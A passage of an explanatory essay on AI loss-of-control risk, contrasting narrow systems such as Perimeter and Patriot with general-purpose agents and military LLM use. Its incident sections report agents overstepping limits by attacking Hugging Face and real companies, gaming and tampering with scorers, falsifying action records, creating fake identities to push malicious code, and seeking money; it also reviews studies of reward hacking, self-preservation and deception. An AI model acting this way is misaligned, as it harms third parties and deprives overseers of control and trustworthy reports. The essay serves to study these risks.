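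The argument therefore depends heavily on that "insofar as". A language model might accept interruption because helpful assistants do so in its training examples, even if a different plan would maximise its reward. The mathematics can't show how far a real agent will go to complete a task, but several tests in 2026 provided some evidence.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a target program through a particular flaw and retrieve secret data, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another, but some found a way to communicate, and hundreds attacked Hugging Face.

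METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the most detailed outside account of what the agents did. METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. They studied more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts, which include the reasoning each agent wrote down as it worked.

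Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw in the target program didn't provide a way in. Agents with these tasks began looking for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents eventually used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, the agents needed only four hours to find a general way to produce correct flags without doing the tasks. They kept going because they had read a paper about ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, so they tried to learn how the scorer worked in order to deceive or tamper with it. This seems to have been the main reason for attacking Hugging Face, though some agents gave other reasons, such as finding solutions to particular tasks or obtaining login details.

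As METR understands it, OpenAI had never put the check in place, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anybody.

Access to Hugging Face was an instrumental goal for the agents, who wanted it to learn about the scorer and so get a better score. METR also found that some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned tasks but joined it anyway. The agents were fairly well organised. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received work that traced back to it.

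This evidence is unusually rich, but it has weaknesses. OpenAI decided what the investigation would cover and could remove confidential information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. An agent's written reasoning may also leave out the real causes of its behaviour, just as people's explanations of their own choices can.

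The agents are not representative of AI agents in general either. Most of the activity came from one unreleased model, which OpenAI calls "highly persistent". GPT-5.6 Sol, also in the test, accounted for only about 5 per cent.

### Fake identities and a search for money

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found similar behaviour in the same month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an evaluation in which seven models tried to complete challenges on simulated computer networks. AISI gave the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what they could do.

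In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21 per cent), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (about 3 per cent).

These percentages make the runs look more independent than they were. Most of the 19 actions came from one long effort by one agent. Another agent left public messages offering to cooperate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused the accounts and materials it left behind.

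In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to press a volunteer maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no evidence that anyone suffered harm. AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving the test system and stopped every run within about an hour. Schneier on Security's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026) calls this kind of behavior "genie behavior", a fitting comparison because genies in stories often grant wishes in ways the wisher would never have wanted.

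After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Logan Graham, who leads a testing team at Anthropic, called it "the first true AI safety incident", as Kellman and Bahr report. Anthropic then searched its own records and found incidents going back to April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

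In all six runs, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access. That was false because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the firm that ran the tests. Each of the three models involved responded differently when it found signs that its targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company that had the same name as the fictional target. In all four of its runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it continued each time. It reached a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
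- Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code, where it ran on 15 real systems in about an hour. Early in the run, the model wrote that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then convinced itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026.
- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 possible targets and broke into one company's application. Later it concluded that the target was real and stopped.

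The Mythos 5 run contains a particularly clear series of instrumental goals. To upload the software, the model needed an account, which required an email address, which in turn required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number, so it tried several ways of getting money to pay for one. These all failed, but it eventually found another way to open the account. Nobody had asked it to acquire money, and it had no use for money apart from the task.

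AISI found unauthorised actions in about one in 12 of its runs, while Anthropic found break-ins in about one in 23,500. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and counted many kinds of unauthorised action, whereas Anthropic counted only successful break-ins, across a much larger collection of tests. Neither figure estimates how often agents misbehave in ordinary use, where models normally have more safeguards and their tasks rarely involve attacking computers.

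### Were the tests to blame?

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to a failure of test design and operation than of the models' values. Claude had instructions to break into a computer and a false assurance that it couldn't reach a real one. Such tests often contain realistic companies and websites, so a convincing target didn't clearly show that the exercise had gone wrong. Anthropic found no sign that any model was pursuing a goal of its own.

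Mistakes by people also contributed to the other incidents. OpenAI gave some agents impossible tasks. In some of AISI's runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the intended task. AISI also hadn't told the agents to leave real people alone, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told.

This gave the agents the opportunity to misbehave and some of the pressure to do so, but it doesn't fully explain what they did. AISI found that some agents went outside the test even when they had everything they needed to complete it properly. Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that it had reached a real company, although in two of the four runs it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic has an obvious interest in blaming the test setup, but it also concedes that Mythos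 5 went further than it ideally should have, whatever the model believed about its surroundings.

A badly configured Patriot missile system could at worst fire at the wrong target, but a configuration error can lead a general-purpose agent to pursue a long plan that the people responsible had never considered. When people set up a test badly for Mythos 5, for example, it tried to raise money to buy a phone number.

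Earlier experiments had shown that a language model can recognise that an action is dangerous and still take it. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested nine models that are now old, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 328 risky situations. When asked whether a described action was risky, the models answered correctly more than 98 per cent of the time. When the same models had to continue the task as agents with simulated tools, they acted safely in only about 13 per cent of cases on average.

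That second figure reflects a strict standard, since an action passed only if another language model gave it the top safety score. But the gap seems real. When Tang and colleagues had the same model review each proposed action before the agent took it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's pass rate rose from 18 to 80 per cent. While working on a task, the model often didn't apply relevant knowledge it already had. Similarly, some of the OpenAI agents noted that the attack was outside their assignment and then joined it.

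Training may be part of the cause. If agents sometimes cheat during training and score better for it, training will make cheating more common. Greenblatt notes that, according to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May. This doesn't establish that training rewarded the behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists this among the questions METR wants outside researchers to examine, along with whether the developers' planned fixes would address the real causes.

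### How strong is the evidence for loss of control?

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is the most systematic review of the earlier evidence. The researchers define loss of control as a situation in which developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system, and they concentrate on systems that actively seek power. They selected 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025, covering eight properties that could contribute to loss of control. Three of the researchers rated each study on whether it measured the right property, whether it covered enough of that property, and whether its results were likely to apply outside the experiment.

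Their overall judgement is that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence, not its probability. Six of the eight properties, including reward hacking, self-preservation and strategic deception, received the same rating. Evidence on whether models can copy themselves and survive independently was contradictory. Evidence on situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, pointed slightly against it.

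The studies of reward hacking show why the rating wasn't higher. In one, researchers trained models on tasks that became easier and easier to cheat on. The models then sometimes rewrote the program that calculated their reward, although nobody had trained them to. Further training didn't eliminate the behaviour, but it happened in less than 1 per cent of cases, and ordinary training might never produce it. The evidence on self-preservation came from artificial crises. One study put 16 models in scenarios where a harmful action was the only way to keep their goal, so it is hard to tell whether the models tend to preserve themselves or to solve the problem as given.

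Other reviewers could reasonably have rated these properties differently. Uuk and colleagues calculated that strategic deception would be the only property still rated weakly plausible under stricter scoring. Under more generous scoring, deception and the ability to act independently would both become highly plausible.

None of the 19 studies got the top score for how well its findings apply outside the laboratory. The 2026 incidents help address this weakness because they involved newer agents and affected real companies and people. They considerably strengthen the case that agents will hack rewards and deceive people without being told to. An investigator of the Hugging Face attack calls it "a major warning shot" in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

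The incidents are also weaker evidence than experiments, because nobody reran the same agents with tasks they could complete, or with a truthful statement about internet access, to see which change would have prevented the behaviour. AISI can't yet say when its agents recognised that they were acting in the real world. Models that can tell a test from real use also create problems for testing in general. These were still cybersecurity tests, in which the agents were assigned to attack a computer.

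People also did not lose control in any lasting sense. Uuk and colleagues cite a scale that grades loss-of-control events by how much damage they do and how hard they are to stop. AISI's incident seems to belong at the lowest level, which covers events that do little damage and are easy to end. The OpenAI case was more serious. The agents worked for days before OpenAI recognised what they were doing, and Greenblatt says the compromise of the company's own systems continued after 13 July, outside the period he investigated.

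### Would Skynet have behaved like this?

Skynet starts a nuclear war because its operators try to switch it off. The agents in the 2026 tests were apparently only trying to get a flag or a passing score. In this respect they are closer to Colossus and WOPR, which use unacceptable means to pursue the goals people gave them.

To learn more about the scorer, some of the OpenAI agents recruited agents to submit an answer and see what happened, deliberately ending their own runs. Agents that had already concluded they would fail sometimes took such risks to collect information for the rest.

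This fits the theory of instrumental goals better than it fits the film. In that theory, an agent has reason to keep running only if doing so helps it achieve its goals. It has none if it has already failed its task, or if it can help others finish theirs by stopping. The absence of self-defence is therefore less reassuring than it sounds. These agents mostly didn't have to choose between accepting shutdown and completing a task they could still finish, so the incidents are little evidence of what they would have done.

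An agent can also interfere with human oversight without wanting to escape it. Agents falsified part of the record of their own actions in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts in METR's collection. The examples were small and easy to spot, and Greenblatt says the agents rarely seemed to intend to deceive people. They were trying to fool an automatic scorer. But the investigators relied on the same transcripts to find out what the agents had done, so a more convincing forgery would have misled them too.

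## What limits the harm each kind of system can do?

An air defence battery with 16 loaded interceptors can hit at most 16 targets before people reload it. No software error can raise that limit, and an engineer can work it out without reading the code. If each interceptor hit an airliner carrying 300 people, 4,800 people on board would die.

The same method works for the direct harm from most narrow systems. We list the equipment people have connected to the system and work out the most harm that equipment could do. With a general-purpose agent, the list is only a starting point, because the agent may be able to use one connection to get another.

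### Actions that lead to more actions

Suppose a company lets an agent read one folder of files and send email. The agent could end up with far more access than that:

| Step | What the agent does | What it can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts work | Read one folder and send email |
| 1 | Finds a password in an old file | Also log in to the company's cloud account |
| 2 | Logs in | Also rent computers and read the customer database |
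| 3 | Runs programs on the rented computers | Also start more agents and write to every customer |

We can write this as a set of actions that grows:

$$A_{t+1} = A_t \cup N(A_t)$$

Here $A_t$ is the set of actions available after step $t$, $N(A_t)$ is the set of new actions the agent can gain by using those, and $\cup$ combines the two sets. Tracking and firing give the air defence battery no new abilities, so $N(A_0)$ is empty and its set of actions never grows. The limit on the office agent's harm depends on everything it can reach by the final step, but an inspector who listed its connections on the first day would have found only two.

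People can also give a system more ways to act. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a system's affordances, the resources and opportunities it has for affecting the world, and its permissions, the authorisations it has to use them. It warns that future systems could manipulate poorly informed users into granting more of both. For example, the office agent might not need the password if it could persuade an administrator by email to give it access.

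The set doesn't grow forever. The office agent would stop at step 0 if the folder contained no password and the administrator refused to help. On an isolated computer whose operators never act on its requests, the original list might be nearly complete. But to be sure of the limit, a company would have to know every forgotten password and software flaw within the agent's reach, and no company knows that about its own network. The limit also depends on the agent's skill. A better model may find a flaw that the old one missed, even with the same connections.

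### What agents can use now

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) collected 177,436 publicly available tools for agents that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to other software. There were about 4,900 such tools in January 2025, so the number grew 36-fold in 13 months.

Stein used a language model to sort the tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something, for example by editing a file or sending a payment. Action tools made up 36 per cent of the collection, but their share of downloads rose from 27 to 65 per cent between November 2024 and February 2026. Most were for software development. The number of servers (packages of tools) that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. The collection also included tools for filing taxes and navigating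 drones.

Tools that open up a wide environment, such as a web browser or a whole computer, matter most to the growing set. They made up 14 per cent of the collection but 45 per cent of downloads. A tool that transfers one cryptocurrency has a fairly clear worst case, whereas a browser, also a single entry on a list of connections, can lead to a bank, a shop or a government website. Agents also help make new tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 per cent of new servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026.

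These figures describe the tools available, and any one agent has only a small part of them. Stein had download data for about a fifth of the servers, and a download doesn't prove that an agent ever used the tool. The sorting was also imprecise, as human experts agreed with the model's classification of tools as narrow or general only 72 per cent of the time. But the collection leaves out private tools companies build for themselves, so agents as a group have access to more tools than these figures include.

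### Perimeter

A narrow system can still cause a catastrophe if people connect it to nuclear weapons. The closest real equivalent to the Doomsday Machine is Perimeter, also called Dead Hand, which the Soviet Union put into service in 1985 because its leaders feared that a surprise attack would kill them before they could order retaliation. Perimeter's command missiles would transmit the launch order directly to other missiles in their silos, bypassing every level of command in between.

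*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) explains that in peacetime, Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. The country's leaders first had to send a preliminary command, which made a launch possible without ordering it. A reserve command post could then give the order, but only after confirming that nuclear weapons had exploded and that it had lost both the leadership and the General Staff's main command post. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded*, former Soviet colonel Valery Yarynich described a similar series of checks, after which launch authority passed to the crew of a bunker.

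Former officials disagree about whether the system could ever have launched missiles without that crew. Viktor Surikov, a missile designer, said in a 1993 interview that he and his staff had designed an automatic trigger with sensors for light, radiation and ground shaking (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*). By his account, two of his superiors approved it, but Marshal Sergei Akhromeev rejected it on the advice of General Varfolomei Korobushin, and it "was never realized". But Korobushin had said in 1992 that the country had a system that would launch its missiles automatically once someone switched it on in a crisis.

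Podvig's evidence favours Surikov. Soviet documents show that officials in the 1980s discussed switching on an automatic mode in a crisis and telling the enemy about it, but the idea had too little support and the system never operated that way. It is still unknown how much freedom the crew had to refuse. RAND, an American research organisation, calls Dead Hand an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. Both this description and Podvig's could be true, because a few officers in a bunker are not national leaders.

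The dispute bears on how likely a mistaken launch was, but makes little difference to the worst case. The conditions for a launch would fit into a few lines of code, but the possible damage depends on the missiles the system can launch. One Soviet document that Podvig cites assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive an attack and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

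The designers of the wider Soviet command system tried to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid impact, but nobody could test whether they had succeeded.

### Narrow tools and malicious people

A narrow system with no connection to a weapon can still do harm if its output helps someone make one. In 2022, Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described an experiment in which they took software they normally used to look for new medicines and made it seek out toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. In less than six hours, it proposed about 40,000 candidates, including a known nerve agent. The team didn't make any of the molecules, and the software's predictions of toxicity could have been wrong. But the experiment didn't require general intelligence, and the researchers had previously given little thought to how someone might misuse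 their work.

Later assessments of biological design tools are mixed. In 2025 the US National Academies concluded that existing tools could help design fairly simple things such as toxins but could not design a new virus, and that turning any design into a physical product was still a serious obstacle. The international review by Bengio and colleagues (2026) raises more concern about access. It cites an assessment that rated nearly a quarter of the leading biological tools as having high potential for misuse, and more than half of those were openly available. A separate survey of 375 tools found that only about 3 per cent had any safeguards. These ratings concern what somebody might do with a tool and don't show that anyone has used one to make a weapon.

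Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* argues that a malicious expert could develop a new biological weapon using a model that has strong biological abilities but isn't AGI. This is plausible, though the article's examples of harm also include translation and GPT-4o's excessive flattery. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model, so its flattery is evidence that a system can do harm without being AGI. It is harder to show that a narrow system can cause a catastrophe.

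A design tool can only ever produce descriptions of molecules. The person reading a description can then look for equipment, materials and help, and so provides the generality that the tool lacks. The harm the tool adds is the difference between the harm this person could do with it and without it. That difference may be small for a beginner who can't make the molecule, and much larger for a trained chemist with a laboratory.

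### War by misunderstanding

People can also turn a small error into a war. In January 1995, Russian radar detected a scientific rocket launched from Norway. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the alert reached the three briefcases that Russia's leaders use to authorise nuclear weapons. President Boris Yeltsin and his advisers held an emergency conference while following the rocket on their screens. The crisis ended after about eight minutes, perhaps two minutes before the deadline for a decision.

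How close this came to war depends on what Russia's leaders would have done at the deadline. Podvig says that Soviet procedures relied on waiting until nuclear weapons had exploded, because the Soviet Union expected enough of its missiles to survive an attack that it didn't need to use them quickly. He thinks the basic arrangements have probably stayed the same. Surikov, however, said that well-informed Soviet leaders doubted their forces could survive an attack and respond, so they planned to strike first in a crisis. If he was right, a false alarm was much more dangerous than Podvig's description suggests. Since 2020, Russia's published doctrine has also included the option of using nuclear weapons after receiving reliable data about a missile launch, though Podvig notes that this may be partly intended to keep enemies guessing.

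A computer's false alarm is more dangerous when it reaches people who are afraid and already looking for evidence of an attack. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, decided that its main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear attack, according to History News Network's *The Soviet Side of the 1983 War Scare*. In autumn 1983 the Soviet leadership received warnings that NATO exercises could lead to war.

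Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, argues that military AI increases this danger by speeding up events, so leaders may feel that they have to authorise a response before they understand what is happening. No measurements support her forecast, but time pressure was also a danger in earlier false alarms, when officers needed a few minutes to compare one source with another.

Keeping fewer missiles on high alert would limit the damage from a mistaken launch, but leaders would be under the same pressure to launch quickly. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, argued that cutting these missiles to about 500 warheads on each side would not reduce the risk of a mistaken launch, because Russian forces would be about as vulnerable to a first strike as before.

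### Three degrees of loss of control

Writers on AI use "loss of control" for anything from a deleted database to the end of humanity. Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that fitted at least one of four official definitions. Only 12 contained enough detail to estimate the economic damage. They proposed three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is fairly easy to contain. One example is a coding agent that deleted a company's database after being told to change nothing.
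- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult to contain, though people eventually can.
- Strict loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, such as human extinction.

The border between the first two is about $1.4 billion in damage. Stix and colleagues took it from a US government threshold for events of national importance and adjusted it for inflation. They then placed each scenario on a scale from 0 to 100, where $D$ is the damage in dollars and $550 trillion, their highest estimate, scores 100:

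$$\text{score} = 100 \times \frac{\log_{10} D}{\log_{10}(5.5 \times 10^{14})}$$

The $1.4 billion border scores 62, which makes it look more than halfway to extinction, but the $550 trillion figure for extinction is about 390,000 times as large. Even the least costly of the 12 scenarios would cost about $30 billion, which is above the border, so none of them is a deviation. The incidents of 2026 apparently are deviations, since nobody has reported damage close to $1.4 billion.

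The scale is supposed to measure both the severity of a harm and its persistence, or how hard it is to interrupt. But Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both, so their graph can't represent an event that is terrible but easy to stop, or minor but very hard to stop. Their definition of persistence is more useful than the graph. It covers both how hard it is to stop the system from doing anything else harmful and how hard it is to interrupt the harm it has already started.

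A comparison of narrow and general systems shows that the difficulty of stopping a system doesn't always match the damage it has done. If Perimeter had launched missiles by mistake, cutting its power afterwards would have been simple, but nobody could have called the missiles back. A general agent that has copied passwords and opened accounts may do little damage at first, but finding everything it can still use takes weeks.

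Most of the definitions that Stix and colleagues quote apply only to advanced or general-purpose AI. Under these definitions, a mistaken launch by a simple trigger might not count as loss of control, even if it killed as many people as a launch caused by a general-purpose agent. Transformer claims that loss of control depends on AGI. That may be true of strict loss of control, but agents that were not AGI have already caused deviations.

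### Likelihood, warning and recovery

Failures of narrow systems are easier to count. The Patriot missile system's record in 2003 gives a failure rate per flight. That rate won't hold in the next war, but engineers know which conditions to vary when they test the system again. The failure rate of a general agent depends on the task, the tools and the model, all of which change within months.

Uuk and colleagues point out that truly realistic experiments on the most dangerous abilities may be impossible to carry out responsibly. Weak evidence for these abilities is therefore partly a result of what researchers are willing to test.

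The two kinds of system also give people different amounts of warning. A missile crew may have seconds to prevent a mistake, but a wrongly fired interceptor is obvious once it has launched. OpenAI had days to stop the attack on Hugging Face, but more time helps only if somebody is monitoring the right activity. Uuk and colleagues warn that people might never detect the most serious incidents or trace them to a particular system.

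Recovery is even harder if the system works against it. Uuk and colleagues distinguish unpredictable systems from those that resist correction. Engineers can switch off, repair and retest an unpredictable system, but if a system resists, they can't fully trust its records or its good behaviour during the next test. One of AISI's agents created a mild version of this problem when it left behind accounts that weren't removed by ending its run.

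### When copies fail together

Both kinds of system often run as many copies of the same software. Suppose each of 1,000 copies has a one in 1,000 chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, about one copy fails per day on average, and ten or more fail on the same day less than once in a million days. If every failure comes from one shared fault, all 1,000 copies fail together on about one day in 1,000, and none fail on the other days. The average is still one failure a day, but the worst day has 1,000 times that many.

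Stein warns that many agents depend on the same few language models. A bad update to one model could affect every agent built on it, including those in banks and power companies. He adds that such wider effects of large-scale agent use are still mostly theoretical.

Copies of narrow systems share faults too. Every Patriot battery with the same software will misclassify the same kind of aircraft. But a battery makes that mistake only when it encounters such an aircraft, and it has a limited supply of interceptors. Sixty batteries with 16 interceptors each could hit at most 960 targets, and one battery can't persuade another to fire. Agents that communicate, however, can pass on a plan, as the OpenAI agents did when they recruited one another to attack Hugging Face.

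### What generality adds

If Soviet engineers had replaced Perimeter's checks with a general-purpose agent whose goal was to ensure retaliation, the worst case would hardly differ, because the missiles would be the same. But there would be many more ways to reach it. Perimeter's checks can only respond to reports of explosions and the loss of the line to Moscow. An agent with access to the military network might cut the line itself or alter the reports, if it worked out that these were the conditions for a launch. It might also treat an officer who tried to disconnect it as an obstacle to its goal.

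Those extra routes depend on access as well as intelligence. If the same agent could only display text on a screen in the bunker, it would have to persuade the officers to launch the missiles.

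## What changes when armed forces use general-purpose models?

The US military's Spot Report Agent is a single-purpose tool that helps officials report incidents quickly. According to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* (2026), a Pentagon team made it for the White House's World Cup task force, and it shortened a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. The team builds such tools on platforms like GenAI.mil, which run general-purpose models.

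A military tool built on a general-purpose model is narrow only because of its instructions and the systems it is connected to, like the airline's luggage chatbot. An officer can give the model a new job by typing a paragraph, whereas converting a Patriot battery to another purpose would take years of engineering.

### What the models do

GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for general-purpose models, already offered Google's Gemini when officials added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok on 31 August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The Pentagon approved OpenAI's product for unclassified work after months of security testing (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). In June, Hale put the number of users at 1.5 million (2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*). By September, the portal had more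 than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*).

Most military use of general-purpose models is office work, such as summarising documents and drafting text. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes an official who complained that GenAI.mil couldn't build agents or work inside an email inbox, and that a job taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes with Claude at home. The same article includes a Navy photograph of sailors learning to build AI agents, so access apparently varies from user to user.

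Maven, which is closer to combat, began in 2017 as a project to recognise objects in drone video, a fairly narrow task. Today's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, combines many sources of military data and lets users ask a language model questions. The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found Grok much faster than either. In October the Marine Corps told units at every level to give authorised staff their own Maven accounts.

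In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX (which owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The War Department (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) says in its announcement, *Classified Networks AI Agreements* (2026), that the companies will put their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use". *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026), from Senator Warren's office, quotes the department's more specific aims, which are to combine data, improve understanding of a situation and "augment warfighter decision-making". The letter also raises concerns about misuse and about how much Congress and the public will learn about what the models do.

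In the newest plan, proposed on 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters, an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by 1 October 2027, but a new command of this type needs legislation. The memo's mission statement covers unmanned systems and does not mention language models.

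| Deployment | State in late 2026 | Publicly described role of the language model |
|---|---|---|
| GenAI.mil | In wide use for unclassified work | Summarises and drafts; agents carry out parts of some office tasks |
| Maven Smart System | In use, with models from several companies | Answers questions about military data and supports decisions |
| Agreements for classified networks | Announced in May | Summarises and helps people decide, which can include recommending |
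| Government-tuned versions of commercial models | On GenAI.mil since August | Same office work as other models there |
| Autonomous Warfare Command | Proposed | None announced; the drones themselves may act |

None of these descriptions involves a language model choosing a target and firing at it. But "operational use" could include planning an attack or carrying one out. The boundary between recommending and acting also depends on how carefully a person reviews each recommendation. If an officer approves each one after 20 seconds, as one officer said he did with Lavender, the model has in practice made most of the decision.

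### The military case

Armed forces have plenty of work that language models do well. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads the team behind the Spot Report Agent, says another of the team's agents cut a cyber workflow at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15. Army recruiters have a chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, that tells them which waiver an applicant needs. Much of the military's information is in databases that few people can search. MeriTalk's *DOD Officials Detail Push to Make Data Ready for Mission AI* (2026) describes GenAI.mil as a way to bring models to that data. The Defense Logistics Agency wants to predict shortages early because some weapon parts take two to five years to buy and deliver.

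A general-purpose model can be especially useful when a problem arises that nobody has written software for. Hetrick's team built one of its agents in a tent, alongside the soldiers who needed it. A traditional military software project might take years, and the problem would have changed by then.

Officials also cite competition. Graham reports that the Pentagon's top AI officer responded to calls for slower AI development by saying that "unilateral disarmament is the wrong approach". If an enemy plans in an hour and your staff need a day, their careful work may arrive too late to matter.

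Hetrick has an obvious interest in good results, and his figures measure only time. They don't show how many mistakes the agents made or how long people spent finding them. The competitive argument is also incomplete. It gives armed forces a reason to adopt tools that improve decisions, but not to copy an enemy's bad planning tool.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The maker of a general-purpose model has to consider whether its contracts need a clause against spying on citizens, an issue that led to a court case in 2026. A company that sells ship-defence guns doesn't need such a clause, because the guns can't be used to spy.

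Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on classified US networks, and it held a $200 million Pentagon contract. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use" of Claude, but Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove the company from the federal supply chain. Four days later, Hegseth formally found that Claude posed a "significant supply chain risk", according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The Pentagon's chief information officer then gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

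The Pentagon holds that the law should set the limits on military software and that suppliers shouldn't add their own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that current law has gaps that would, for example, let the government carry out mass surveillance with data that companies sell legally. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* (2026) reports this argument.

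OpenAI signed a contract and announced three limits of its own: no domestic mass surveillance, no autonomous weapons and no automated high-risk decisions. In a leaked memo, Amodei called the contract "80% safety theater", and legal experts doubted that the limits meant much unless the contract included explicit exceptions. The companies' stated limits are very similar, so their main disagreement seems to be about who can enforce them.

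Anthropic challenged the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply chain risk under two laws, winning one case and losing the other. On 27 August a federal court in California ruled for the company. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", and the judge held that enforcing a contract in good faith doesn't qualify. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under a law that covers anyone who may "manipulate" a product's design or operation. The majority decided that training Claude to refuse some tasks counts as manipulation. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but considered them irrelevant.

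This reasoning could apply well beyond Anthropic, since every major developer trains its models to refuse some requests. In a brief supporting the company, seventeen former national security officials similarly argued that companies can't promise safe products if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a ban (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, 2026). They also said that Hegseth had announced his decision before finding reasons for it.

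The Pentagon also has a reasonable worry about retraining. When a supplier retrains a model, the model's behavior can change in every military job that uses it, and users might not find out until it refuses an order.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. A think tank aligned with Trump opposed the request, citing Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI (Foretek, 2026, *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight*). On 18 November the government told the court that the case raised no legal question important enough for a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*) predicted that the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour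 of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not yet decided. Michael had said in September that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work had already moved to other companies' models.

### Simulated nuclear crises

If language models advise commanders, it matters whether they favour escalation. In an early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), several models escalated simplified conflicts. Those models are now long out of date.

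In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a more elaborate test with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each model played the leader of a nuclear-armed country. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

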